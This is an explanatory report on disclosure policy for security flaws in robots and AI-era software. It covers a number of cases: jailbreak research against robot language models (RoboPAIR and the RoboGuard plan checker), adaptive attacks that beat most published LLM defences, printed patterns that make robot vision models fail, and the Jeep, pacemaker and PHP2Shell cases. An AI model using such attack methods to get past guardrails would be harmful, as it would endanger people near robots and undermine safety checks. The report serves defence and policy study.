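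Controlled tests mostly support the maintainers' impression. *HoF-Bench* (2026) asked cheaper models to find 95 real flaws that AI had already discovered. Given context about the code, ten models together found 84. GPT-5.6 luna alone found 65 in four passes for $128, and a mixture of three inexpensive models found 70 for $66. Because AI had already found these flaws once, they are presumably easier for AI to find than average. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reported a much weaker result. Even when told which file to search, GPT-5.5 found only two of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Claude Opus 4.7 found one. Those models are no longer the strongest, so the result is less informative about what attackers can do now.

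For most robots, *r* is probably lower than for Linux. Anyone can download the Linux source code, but studying a robot often means buying one and extracting its software, so fewer people do it. Closed software isn't much of an obstacle to AI, though. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), AI agents searched compiled parts of Windows. The most successful model found 116 different bugs, and the cheapest cost about $11 per bug. IOActive's agent had little trouble with three consumer robots, and the owner of a DJI vacuum came across a serious flaw by accident. A reasonable guess is that *r* is now above 0.1 for popular home robots and below 0.1 for an expensive machine that few people own.

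AI also weakens the case for silence because, as Bagnall points out, language models make it easier to work backwards from a fix to an exploit. In the worked example, a maker that never announces the flaw still sends out an update at month 6. If attackers can learn the flaw from that update, the other 7,000 robots are exposed from then on, and the total at *r* = 0.02 rises from 36,000 to about 129,000. Silence then does worse than coordinated disclosure, even when attackers would have taken years to find the flaw themselves. A maker that corrects its own cloud service, as SharkNinja did, avoids this problem because attackers have no update to study.

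### Can the maker repair it?

The worked example assumes that a fix works. AI should help manufacturers write fixes faster, but it isn't clear that it helps them as much as it helps attackers. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, set AI agents to attack and repair software in five private test environments, including real flaws that were still unknown to the public. Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. (The two tasks had different scoring rules, so small differences mean little.)

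Their more useful finding is that a repair can stop the original exploit without stopping others. In 92 of 524 tests in which the original exploit no longer worked, another exploit still did. Some of those tests involved half-finished repairs, so the share may be lower for finished ones. In a separate experiment, the attacking agent could read each repair before trying again, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. That number is inflated because a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. Still, a maker that blocks only the demonstrated attack may leave customers less safe than they think, and attackers can learn from the publication where to look for another.

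Learned models are harder to repair than ordinary programs because they usually have to be retrained. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) measures how much retraining helps against printed patterns. In simulation, a pattern in the camera's view made OpenVLA, an openly available robot model, fail every time on four sets of tasks. The team then retrained the part of the model that processes images.

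| Set of tasks | Failures without a pattern, before retraining | Failures with the pattern, before retraining | Failures with the pattern, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% | 100% | 39.4% |
| Object | 12.0% | 100% | 58.6% |
| Goal | 26.9% | 100% | 73.9% |
| Long | 48.1% | 100% | 91.2% |

This is an improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the robot still failed nine times out of ten on the long tasks. Retraining also gave some protection against two older kinds of pattern, and it raised average failures in normal use by only 1.6 percentage points. A developer would still have to send the new model to every robot and check that it hadn't lost other abilities.

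Redesigning a model may protect robots better than repairing an existing one. The same attack raised the average failure rate by 74.7 percentage points in OpenVLA but by only 31.4 in Pi0, which its developers trained from the beginning on images from several cameras. Xu and colleagues suspect that this variety explains much of the difference, although the two models also differ in other ways. If they are right, their paper gives developers a good reason to collect more varied training data for the next model, but it does little to protect robots already in use.

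### Do published attacks lead to better defences?

Like many researchers who publish attacks, the RoboPAIR team expected its attack to prompt better defences. Attacks certainly prompt researchers to propose defences, but those defences may not work.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models. The defences added warnings to the model's instructions, trained the model to resist known attacks, filtered its input or output, or relied on a test kept secret from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In one case the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant filter still let 71% of attacks through. In a contest with more than 500 participants,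 people found ways past every defence it covered.

The main problem was how researchers had tested the defences. Many had tested new defences against attacks that worked on earlier models, but a real attacker would change the attack. These defences were for chatbots and software assistants, not robots, but Nasr and colleagues cite a similar history in protection against backdoors and in image recognition, which robots also depend on. A robot maker should therefore be wary of any defence that only its inventors have tried to break.

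These results weaken the argument that attack papers are justified by the better defences they lead to. They also support a different argument for publishing attacks, which Nasr and colleagues use to defend their own paper. They argue that without strong public attacks, companies would go on relying on protection that doesn't work. This argument seems to me to hold only where a company would otherwise have trusted the defence, and it applies better to an attack on a defence than to another attack on an unprotected robot.

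RoboPAIR did lead to one promising defence, built by the same researchers. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan before the robot acts. An engineer first writes general rules, such as not harming people. A separate language model, which never sees the user's messages, uses these rules and the robot's current map of its surroundings to write exact constraints for that situation, such as not driving to the spot where a person is standing. An ordinary program then compares the plan with the constraints and replaces any plan that breaks them. The team proved that this last step always enforces the constraints, so the system fails only when the language model writes the wrong ones. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

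In simulation, RoboPAIR got an unprotected robot to accept harmful plans in 92.3% of attempts. With RoboGuard the figure was 2.3%, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks. The team also let the attack adapt, which many inventors of defences had not done. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and the robot's map, 5.2% of attempts succeeded. On a real Jackal, the small wheeled robot from the original study, RoboGuard stopped all the attacks.

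This is good evidence that publishing an attack can quickly lead to a useful defence. However, the adapted attacks were still versions of the team's own algorithm, and an outsider might find a better one. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. If a printed pattern or a faulty sensor hides a person from the robot, the constraints won't protect that person. And these were research trials, which don't show that manufacturers have put RoboGuard into robots on sale. Attackers can already use RoboPAIR, but RoboGuard won't protect owners until manufacturers install it.

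### The four cases

Case A, a single flaw with a responsive maker, is the easiest. Coordinated disclosure works well, especially if the maker can protect every robot at once by repairing its own cloud service. In the worked example, a complete repair at month 3 would limit total exposure to between about 900 and 14,500 robot-months, and publishing afterwards would add none. If the maker ignores the report, the case for publishing depends on whether publicity will get it to act. Publicity seems to have worked with Shark, but it has produced no public fix for the Vision 60.

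In Case B, where an attack could spread by radio from robot to robot, the simple count is misleading. Fixing half the robots might stop the spread if the others are far apart, but hardly slow it if they share a warehouse. The researcher therefore has more reason to hold back technical details until most owners have installed the update, not just until the maker has released it. A high *r* is a reason to press the maker to hurry, but a weaker reason to publish early, because the first person to use the flaw could do so much damage.

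Whether publishing a general algorithm for finding jailbreaks (Case C) does more good than harm depends on how much it adds to what people can already do. RoboPAIR added little for attackers and led to RoboGuard, so publishing it probably did more good than harm. The balance would be different for an algorithm that reliably defeated RoboGuard if robots near people relied on RoboGuard. Manufacturers would need to know that their protection had failed, but they might have no replacement ready, and the algorithm would let attackers do what simple rewording no longer could. The researchers could tell manufacturers and publish the failure rate well before releasing the code.

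The customs of software security are hardest to justify in Case D, a physical object that confuses many models. If no repair exists, publication in the worked example exposes all 10,000 robots for the full 24 months, or 240,000 robot-months. Silence results in about 49,000 at *r* = 0.02 and 220,000 at *r* = 0.5. Silence always leads to less exposure, though the difference is small if attackers would soon make such an object themselves. The case for publication therefore depends on better designs later, and developers can learn much of what they need from the failure rates and the likely cause, without a printable copy of the pattern. Since the known patterns mostly make robots fail and don't let an attacker steer them, the harm from publishing one is probably modest for now.

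## What happened after attacks on cars, medical devices and software were published?

Attacks on cars, pacemakers and web software have been published for long enough to show the effects of publication over many years, while attacks on robots have not yet been. A successful attack on a car or pacemaker can also injure someone, as an attack on a robot can.

### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, was driving it. Greenberg had agreed to the demonstration, but it took place on a highway without the consent of the other drivers. PBS reported that the two researchers were in a basement miles away. They cut the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car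 Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

By then Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with Chrysler for nearly nine months, Greenberg wrote. The company issued a repair that July but left owners to install it, according to CIO's *Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles after Jeep hack*. Owners typically had to download the repair to a USB drive and plug the drive into the car, which probably few of them did.

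Fiat Chrysler moved much faster after Wired published its story on 21 July. By 23 July it had blocked the attack within the cellular network, which required nothing from owners, according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*. A day later it recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Security Affairs' *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Vehicles After Jeep Cherokee PoC Hack* notes that Miller and Valasek had estimated that the flaw affected 400,000 at most.

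Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, reports that the government added to the pressure from publicity by pushing for the recall, which covered only vehicles in the United States. Fiat Chrysler was in a weak position to refuse because it was already in trouble with the Department of Transportation over 23 earlier recalls. The nine months of private contact probably helped too, since the company could hardly have written and tested a repair in three days.

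The publicity that led to the recall did not include instructions for the attack. On 24 July the best technical summary available to the public was CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), which cited the Wired article and referred to "an unknown vulnerability". *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Miller and Valasek, 2015) gave the technical details on 10 August, after the recall. Greenberg had reported that Miller and Valasek would leave out one step that had taken them months to develop. The publicity therefore warned the cars' owners and gave the company an incentive to act well before anyone could have copied the attack from a paper.

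Binding rules came five years after the Jeep demonstration, when the UN adopted Regulation No. 155 in 2020. Before selling a new model, a manufacturer must show that it manages cyber risk throughout the vehicle's life. The European Union applied the regulation to new models from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. The American road safety regulator issued voluntary guidance in 2016 and 2022. The Jeep demonstration probably helped to get regulators interested, but given the five-year gap, it can't have been the only reason for the UN regulation.

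### The pacemaker and the short seller

A security company called MedSec found flaws in heart devices, including pacemakers, made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, in return for part of any profit, and did not report them to St. Jude. Muddy Waters published its report in August 2016, and St. Jude contested the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). MedSec defended its decision by saying that St. Jude would have ignored a private warning.

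The report was partly right. Researchers at the University of Michigan soon found a possible innocent explanation for one of the crashes it described. But US officials confirmed serious flaws, and CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) credits MedSec with finding those in the pacemakers. Abbott had bought St. Jude by then.

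The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, and the Department of Homeland Security investigated. St. Jude released a first security update in January 2017, according to *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities* (2018). In April the FDA criticised the devices' security, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FDA approves cybersecurity patch for vulnerable pacemakers* (2017). In its warning letter, the FDA found that the company had not properly considered an outside assessment from 2014, which gives MedSec's defence some support.

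The main repair came a year after the Muddy Waters report. The FDA approved new pacemaker software on 23 August 2017 and classed the update as a recall, according to CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) reported that the recall covered some 465,000 pacemakers of six models. Patients kept their implants but had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. The American Hospital Association said there were no known reports of harm to patients from the flaws (AHA, 2017).

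The repair was also risky. The FDA warned that about 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely in earlier updates. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if all 465,000 patients had accepted the update. Patients had to weigh this risk against that of an attack nobody had carried out on a patient. The choice was not easy, and the FDA told them to discuss it with their doctors.

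The flaws were real regardless of MedSec's motive, but the motive gave the public good reason to doubt an important warning. Short selling also rewards the wrong result, because the seller profits when the share price falls, whether or not anyone repairs the device. A manufacturer's bounty instead pays for a report the manufacturer can use. Someone with no financial stake needed to check the claims. The FDA could do that, and it also had the power to make Abbott act.

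### Measuring the effects in software

Two famous cases can't show how often publication speeds up repair or leads to attacks. Researchers have tried to measure both effects in software.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly companies repaired flaws before and after disclosure, using records from the CERT Coordination Center and the website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. If that likelihood stays constant, a six-month wait shrinks to about two and a half months, close to the two months assumed in the earlier example. The study measured only when companies released repairs, which owners still had to install.

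There is also good evidence that publication helps attackers. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they used became public, and found 18 such flaws. Attackers had used them in secret for 312 days on average, and after disclosure the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Supporters of openness can cite the ten months when owners were under attack without knowing it, while critics can cite the rise in attacks after disclosure. Both are right about these flaws, but the study included only flaws that attackers already had, so it can't show what publication does to a flaw that only a researcher knows.

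*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) came closer to testing the choice researchers face between publishing a flaw in full and disclosing it in a limited way. It used security alerts from hundreds of companies to compare attacks on flaws disclosed each way. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more of the companies, but did not increase the total number of attacks. The timing matters a good deal for a product that takes a long time to repair, because more of its owners are still unprotected when attacks start early.

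A repair can alert attackers too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* that attacks jumped when a company repaired a previously secret flaw, then declined. Repairing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

The two readings of these studies are compatible. Publicity seems to make companies repair flaws faster, and publishing the details seems to make attacks happen sooner. The Jeep researchers got much of the faster repair without the earlier attacks by publicizing the flaw separately from the method for exploiting it.

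### Many more flaws in 2026

All four studies describe a period when people found flaws by hand. In 2026 AI greatly increased the number of flaws that researchers publish. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. Another count had reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws and that this share has stayed steady. Because the number of published flaws has doubled, a steady share means that the number attackers use has doubled too. On these counts, attackers would have used about 1,400 flaws so far in 2026 and about 670 in 2025. Additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks grew more slowly, rising by 37% while published flaws rose by 105%, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited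 Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, and attackers had used one of them by then.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is an unreliable measure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now register flaws, so the published total has grown partly for reasons unrelated to attackers. The lists of exploited flaws also miss some. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began using five newly registered flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. None of the flaws was on the government's list.

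Working exploits can also be published very soon after a private warning. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, software for managing websites, told hosting companies about a serious flaw, and a security firm published a working exploit about 27 hours later. According to rfxn, hosts had only that long before widespread attacks began. One record, if its date is genuine, suggests an attacker had already been using the flaw for about four months. Publishing the exploit that early probably did little to alert that attacker's victims, who needed only the warning, and it showed everyone else how to use the flaw.

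Plenty of supposed exploit code is worthless. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August. Fakes made with AI had become common, and the team rejected code collections most often because they contained no exploit. A count of published exploits therefore exaggerates how much help attackers are getting.

### PHP2Shell

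Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, let a stranger run code on a web server. In October 2026 the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, were a test of whether coordinated disclosure still works when AI can find the same flaws.

A PHP developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody had a practical way to exploit it, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported that attackers could use the flaw to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The repair then became the top priority for the foundation's security staff.

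The two years of delay ended because the people who could act on the danger were privately given proof of it. Publicity played no part. A researcher may therefore need to build a working exploit even when there is no good reason to publish it, and a rule that discouraged building exploits would have left this flaw unfixed.

The plan was to get the fix to the largest web hosts before announcing it on 22 October. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes how the plan broke down. The flaws' registration numbers leaked on 20 October, and PHP brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of the attack. Chainguard, a software company that had received the fix in confidence, then released it more than six hours before the agreed time. Chainguard's chief executive said attackers were already using the flaws, but the PHP Foundation objected that its own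 team had found no working exploit in public.

Both could be right, since attackers don't publish everything they use. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak. Those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

After a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, Chainguard's staff used an AI model to find the same flaws that night. Moussouris comments that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". In 2008 she had helped Dan Kaminsky coordinate the repair of a flaw in the internet's address system, and the details stayed secret for 13 days after the repair came out. For open-source software, finding a flaw from a bare announcement may now take one night.

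Accounts of the damage differ. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others restricted access to their sites for a time. Arghire reports mass activity soon after the fix came out. SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October but no mass exploitation. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, also found no initial wave of hacked sites. Probably many people tried and few succeeded. Whittaker attributes the limited damage to coordinated disclosure but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

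The October repair was also incomplete, and PHP had to correct it in November, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). A related flaw became public two days after the October release, and PHP was still preparing a repair on 19 November, according to Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026).

### What is different about robots

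Robot makers have been slower than any of these companies to fix their products. When researchers at IOActive reported flaws to six robot makers in 2017, four replied. Two promised fixes but never released them, and one flaw took more than a year to fix. Updates can also be a weakness, since two of the three consumer robots that the firm tested in 2026 did not reliably check that new software came from the manufacturer. Detailed publication leads to earlier attacks, so it does more harm to robots like these than to a website whose owner can update it in an afternoon.

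Some robot makers go out of business. The 2017 tests included robots from Rethink Robotics, which closed the following year. In 2018 IOActive demonstrated ransomware on the NAO and Pepper robots, and Aldebaran, the French company that developed them, became insolvent in 2025. A buyer may keep supporting a failed company's robots, but owners can't count on it. Publishing an attack can't speed up a fix if nobody is left to write one, but owners still need the warning.

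Many robots have no regulator that can do what the American road safety regulator did for the Jeep. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a household robot that might injure someone, but it would be hard to use that power against a vacuum cleaner that only leaks video. Workplace safety inspectors regulate employers, not the companies that make industrial robots. The maker may also be abroad, like the Chinese and Taiwanese makers of the three robots that IOActive tested in 2026. A government can ban sales of such a company's robots, but it will find it harder to make the company repair those already sold. Where no regulator can force a repair, publicity puts pressure on a company mostly through its customers, and a company with few competitors can ignore them.

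The risk of injury makes both a published exploit and a hurried repair more dangerous. A faulty update could make a humanoid fall on someone, so the maker has good reason to test the update for longer than a web company would. Researchers should allow for the extra testing when they set a disclosure deadline.

Robot owners are better off than St. Jude's patients in one respect. Most owners can switch off a robot or keep it away from children until the maker repairs it, whereas the patients could do very little during the year between the warning and the repair.

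## What happened when states tried to control intrusion software?

In 2013 a group of states agreed to require a licence to export certain hacking tools and the knowledge needed to build them. This control applied earlier than publicity, which puts pressure on a company after a researcher has disclosed a flaw. The states wanted to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments, but their wording also covered ordinary security research, and they took four years to correct it.

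### The spyware trade

During the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, it became clear that some governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how human rights groups sued a French company for supplying the Libyan government with equipment that activists said enabled torture. In 2012 much of the attention moved to FinFisher, a spying program from the British-German company Gamma International. According to Hoffman (2016), its targets included journalists, and the governments of Egypt, Bahrain, Ethiopia and Uganda had reportedly used such tools.

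Privacy International, a British campaign group, pressed its government to use export law against the trade in intrusion software. An export control requires the seller to get its own government's permission before a sale, which lets officials examine the buyer and refuse.

Britain and France negotiated the new controls on intrusion software in 2013 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which then had 41 members. They had in mind the companies Gamma, Hacking Team in Italy and Vupen in France, according to *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016). Wolf was then in charge of export controls at the US Department of Commerce.

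### The definition, clause by clause

The members called the software that worried them "intrusion software". Its definition, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, has two parts, and a program must meet both.

To count as intrusion software, a program must have been built or adapted to escape "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to get past "protective countermeasures". One such countermeasure is sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't affect the rest of the computer. This describes spyware well, but it also describes most serious exploits, because they have to get past these protections on modern computers.

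The program must also either extract or change data, or cause "modification of the standard execution path of a program" so that the program follows outside instructions. The first criterion alone would cover a backup program, so the definition relies mainly on the requirement to evade or defeat protection to exclude such software. The second describes how many exploits take control. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, pointed out that researchers prove a flaw in Windows software by making the vulnerable program open the calculator. This demonstration is harmless but meets the second criterion.

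The definition is also too narrow in places. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) note in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that many attacks exploit mistakes in a program's logic without running instructions from outside the program. The Commerce Department said that malware built only to destroy a system would fall outside the definition.

The definition of intrusion software excludes a few kinds of software by name, including debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and copy protection. It applies to any "network-capable device", with phones and smart meters as examples, and a robot would presumably count too.

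The definition's most important omission is the owner's permission. It doesn't mention the owner at all, yet a consultant whom a bank has hired to test its defences may use the same program as a secret police force. Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation, later told Congress that the members had intended to control "purpose-built suites" of software that an operator uses on a system without its owner's knowledge (House Oversight Committee, *Wassenaar*, 2016, transcript of a joint hearing).

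### Controls on tools and know-how

The members defined intrusion software but did not control the software itself. Wolf explains that otherwise, anyone with an infected computer could have become an exporter without knowing it, for example by forwarding an infected email to someone abroad.

States controlled two things related to intrusion software, but not the software itself. The first was equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software. Access Now, a digital rights group, gives as examples the program an operator uses to run the spyware, and systems that infect a target by tampering with downloads or imitating popular websites. The second was "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" includes technical know-how.

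The control on tools made sense for a company like Hacking Team, which sold a complete package to police and intelligence agencies, but the control on know-how was a poor fit for research. A researcher could send an exploit abroad without a licence, but might need one to explain how it worked. Bratus objected that the explanation is the valuable part, because someone who receives only the code has to repeat the analysis before they can build a general defence.

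The control on tools also caused problems for analysts, who often run captured malware inside a sealed test system to watch what it does. Such a system "communicates with" intrusion software, so on a plain reading it needed a licence.

The control exempted information that was already public, so a researcher might have needed a licence to explain a flaw privately to a foreign manufacturer but not to post everything about it online. If researchers had taken the text literally, the control would have encouraged full disclosure over coordinated disclosure.

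### The American proposal of 2015

The Commerce Department normally puts Wassenaar decisions into American law by issuing a final rule. This time its officials had begun to worry about the scope of the know-how control, so on 20 May 2015 they published a draft and asked for comments.

The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada. Officials would look favourably on exports to foreign branches of US companies, to business partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They would judge other applications case by case, but by default they would refuse anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Officials could also demand the relevant source code.

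Two sentences in the introduction caused most of the alarm. According to one, the controlled tools included products for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its network. According to the other, the controlled know-how included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". To many researchers, this seemed to describe their jobs.

The Commerce Department tried to calm them with a list of questions and answers. It said that information about a vulnerability and its causes would remain uncontrolled, and that only information needed to develop intrusion software, such as how to make an exploit work reliably against a computer's protections, would require a licence. Bratus replied that a useful bug report contains both kinds of information. Software makers give low priority to flaws that existing protections block, so a researcher who wants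 a repair has to show that an exploit gets past those protections.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found the explanations no clearer. A Commerce official had said on a conference call that vulnerability research was not controlled, but that software used to develop zero-day exploits for sale was. EFF (2015) answered that researchers use the same software for both, and that only "the existence of a price tag" separates an academic demonstration from an exploit for sale. This slightly exaggerates, because a commercial exploit usually has to work more reliably than a demonstration. But a licensing officer would have had trouble telling from the code which was which.

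### The reaction

The Commerce Department received more than 260 comments during the 60-day comment period, and Wolf describes virtually all of them as negative. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies formed a coalition against the draft. The Washington Times (2015) reported that in December, 126 members of the House of Representatives, more than a quarter of the chamber, wrote to the president's national security adviser.

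Many of the objections were about sharing knowledge with people rather than exporting products. US law treats sharing controlled know-how with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Bratus led graduate students, many of them foreign, and expected to need licences to discuss their own research with them. He couldn't count on avoiding this by publishing the research first, because manufacturers often insist on confidentiality. His group had to sign a confidentiality agreement to get access to the "smart grid" devices it studied, which help to run electricity networks.

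Companies described the same problem on a larger scale. Symantec told the House hearing that it would need at least 1,000 export licences, up from fewer than a dozen, and that preparing an application took six months on average. VMware, another software company, described a flaw that a researcher in Poland had found while working for a Dutch firm. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the fix were in India. In VMware's view, each step could have needed its own licence.

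The companies' best argument was that the controls would cause delay. In the earlier example of 10,000 vulnerable robots, barring anyone from telling the maker about the flaw for six months would add between about 3,500 and 41,000 robot-months of exposure, depending on how quickly attackers find it. The repair would also arrive six months later. The companies had a commercial interest in avoiding paperwork, but the harm they described would have fallen mostly on their customers.

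The State Department's witness, Vann Van Diepen, defended the principle of control. He said that governments already restrict exports of pathogens that people can dig up in their own back gardens, and that these restrictions have helped security even though they can't be complete. He also said that 31 members had applied the new controls for more than a year "without apparent controversy". VMware's witness, Iain Mulholland, replied that those countries had no security industry comparable to America's. He also held up an enlarged copy of the 40 lines of code for the Heartbleed encryption flaw and said he could spread them with a photocopier.

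Before agreeing to a new control, the Commerce Department consults committees of industry volunteers. The hearing also revealed that these committees had not objected to the wording. Symantec's witness, Cheri McGuire, said that to her knowledge the committees included no cybersecurity companies, and that the text they saw differed from the text the members adopted. Ganzer said the reaction had surprised her, and that many of the criticisms were right.

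### The supporters' case

Many critics of the draft shared its purpose but questioned whether an export list could achieve it. Eva Galperin of EFF, for example, told Hoffman that "something should be done about these kinds of companies".

Human rights groups had done a lot to get the controls adopted, and some thought better wording could save them. In *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, Privacy International warned of overreach soon after the members agreed on the text. It argued that a definition has to be broad enough to catch a spyware maker's next product and precise enough to leave other products alone. Privacy International (2018) told the Commerce Department that licences should apply only to well-defined surveillance technologies, with explicit protection for research.

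This position is stronger than the industry's reply to it. The software industry association BSA said in *The Langevin-McCaul Letter Is a Triumph for Congressional Oversight on Cybersecurity* that the American draft would have no effect on the spread of surveillance technology. But if a government knows a company is selling spyware to a secret police force and has no power to stop the sale, a licensing rule could give it that power, though it might not use it.

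### The British version

Britain had applied the controls before the United States published its draft. EFF considered the British version a better model because it didn't affect vulnerability reporting or fuzzing, a common way to find flaws by feeding a program unexpected input. Britain also exempted mass-market software.

Official guidance from 2015 still left some researchers unsure of their position. In iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, Tom Cross, the technology chief of a security start-up, said that under the guidance a company still needed a licence to send specialised testing tools to its own staff abroad. He also read it as controlling research that explained how an exploit defeats a computer's protections and runs outside instructions. The University of Cambridge (2015) alerted its researchers to the guidance that September.

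Britain's rule was narrower than the one the United States proposed, although both were based on the same Wassenaar text. National drafting couldn't remove every problem, because the definition of intrusion software and the control on know-how came from that text.

### Four years to a repair

The Commerce Department dropped its draft. On 29 February 2016 the Obama administration decided to reopen the international text, and Langevin (2016), in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, thanked the president in the House the same day. (Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman, had helped to organise the December letter.)

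Changing the text required all 41 members to agree, and most of them had already put it into law. The Americans brought technical experts, including Katie Moussouris, to the negotiations and tried to have the intrusion software controls removed, but failed in December 2016. A year later they secured three narrower changes, which are described in *Information Security Controls* (2021) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules.

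The members changed the control to cover tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than tools that "operate" or "communicate with" it. The new wording fits a spyware operator's console much better than an analyst's test system. They also excluded software that only delivers updates with the owner's permission.

The most important change for research was an exclusion for know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. A Polish researcher therefore does not need permission to explain an exploit to an American software company for either purpose.

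The exclusion has gaps. It covers communication meant to lead to a repair, so it may not cover two academics in different countries who privately develop a new technique before any manufacturer is involved. It also applies only to know-how, not to the controlled tools. The members kept the old definition of intrusion software, along with a note that governments may still check whether people are complying.

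### The American rule of 2021

The United States adopted the controls in October 2021, and they took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Exporting a controlled item anywhere but Canada in principle requires a licence, but most exports need none because the rule includes a broad licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports.

Whether the exception applies depends mainly on the country and on whether the recipient is part of a government. The table shows when it covers intrusion tools, using the 2021 country groups as the bureau and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) describe them.

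| Recipient | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Private company in most countries | Yes |
| Private company in Saudi Arabia, Egypt or the United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| Government body in Saudi Arabia, Egypt or the United Arab Emirates | No |
| Private company in China or Russia | Only for disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is, for example, a bank, a hospital or a US subsidiary |
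| Government body in China or Russia | No |
| Anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria | No |

"No" means that the exporter has to apply for a licence, which the government may refuse. The requirement covers exports to government bodies in 48 countries, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, such as helping their national incident response teams. "Government" includes state-run research institutes and anyone acting on a government's behalf, so a ministry can't avoid the rule simply by buying through a contractor.

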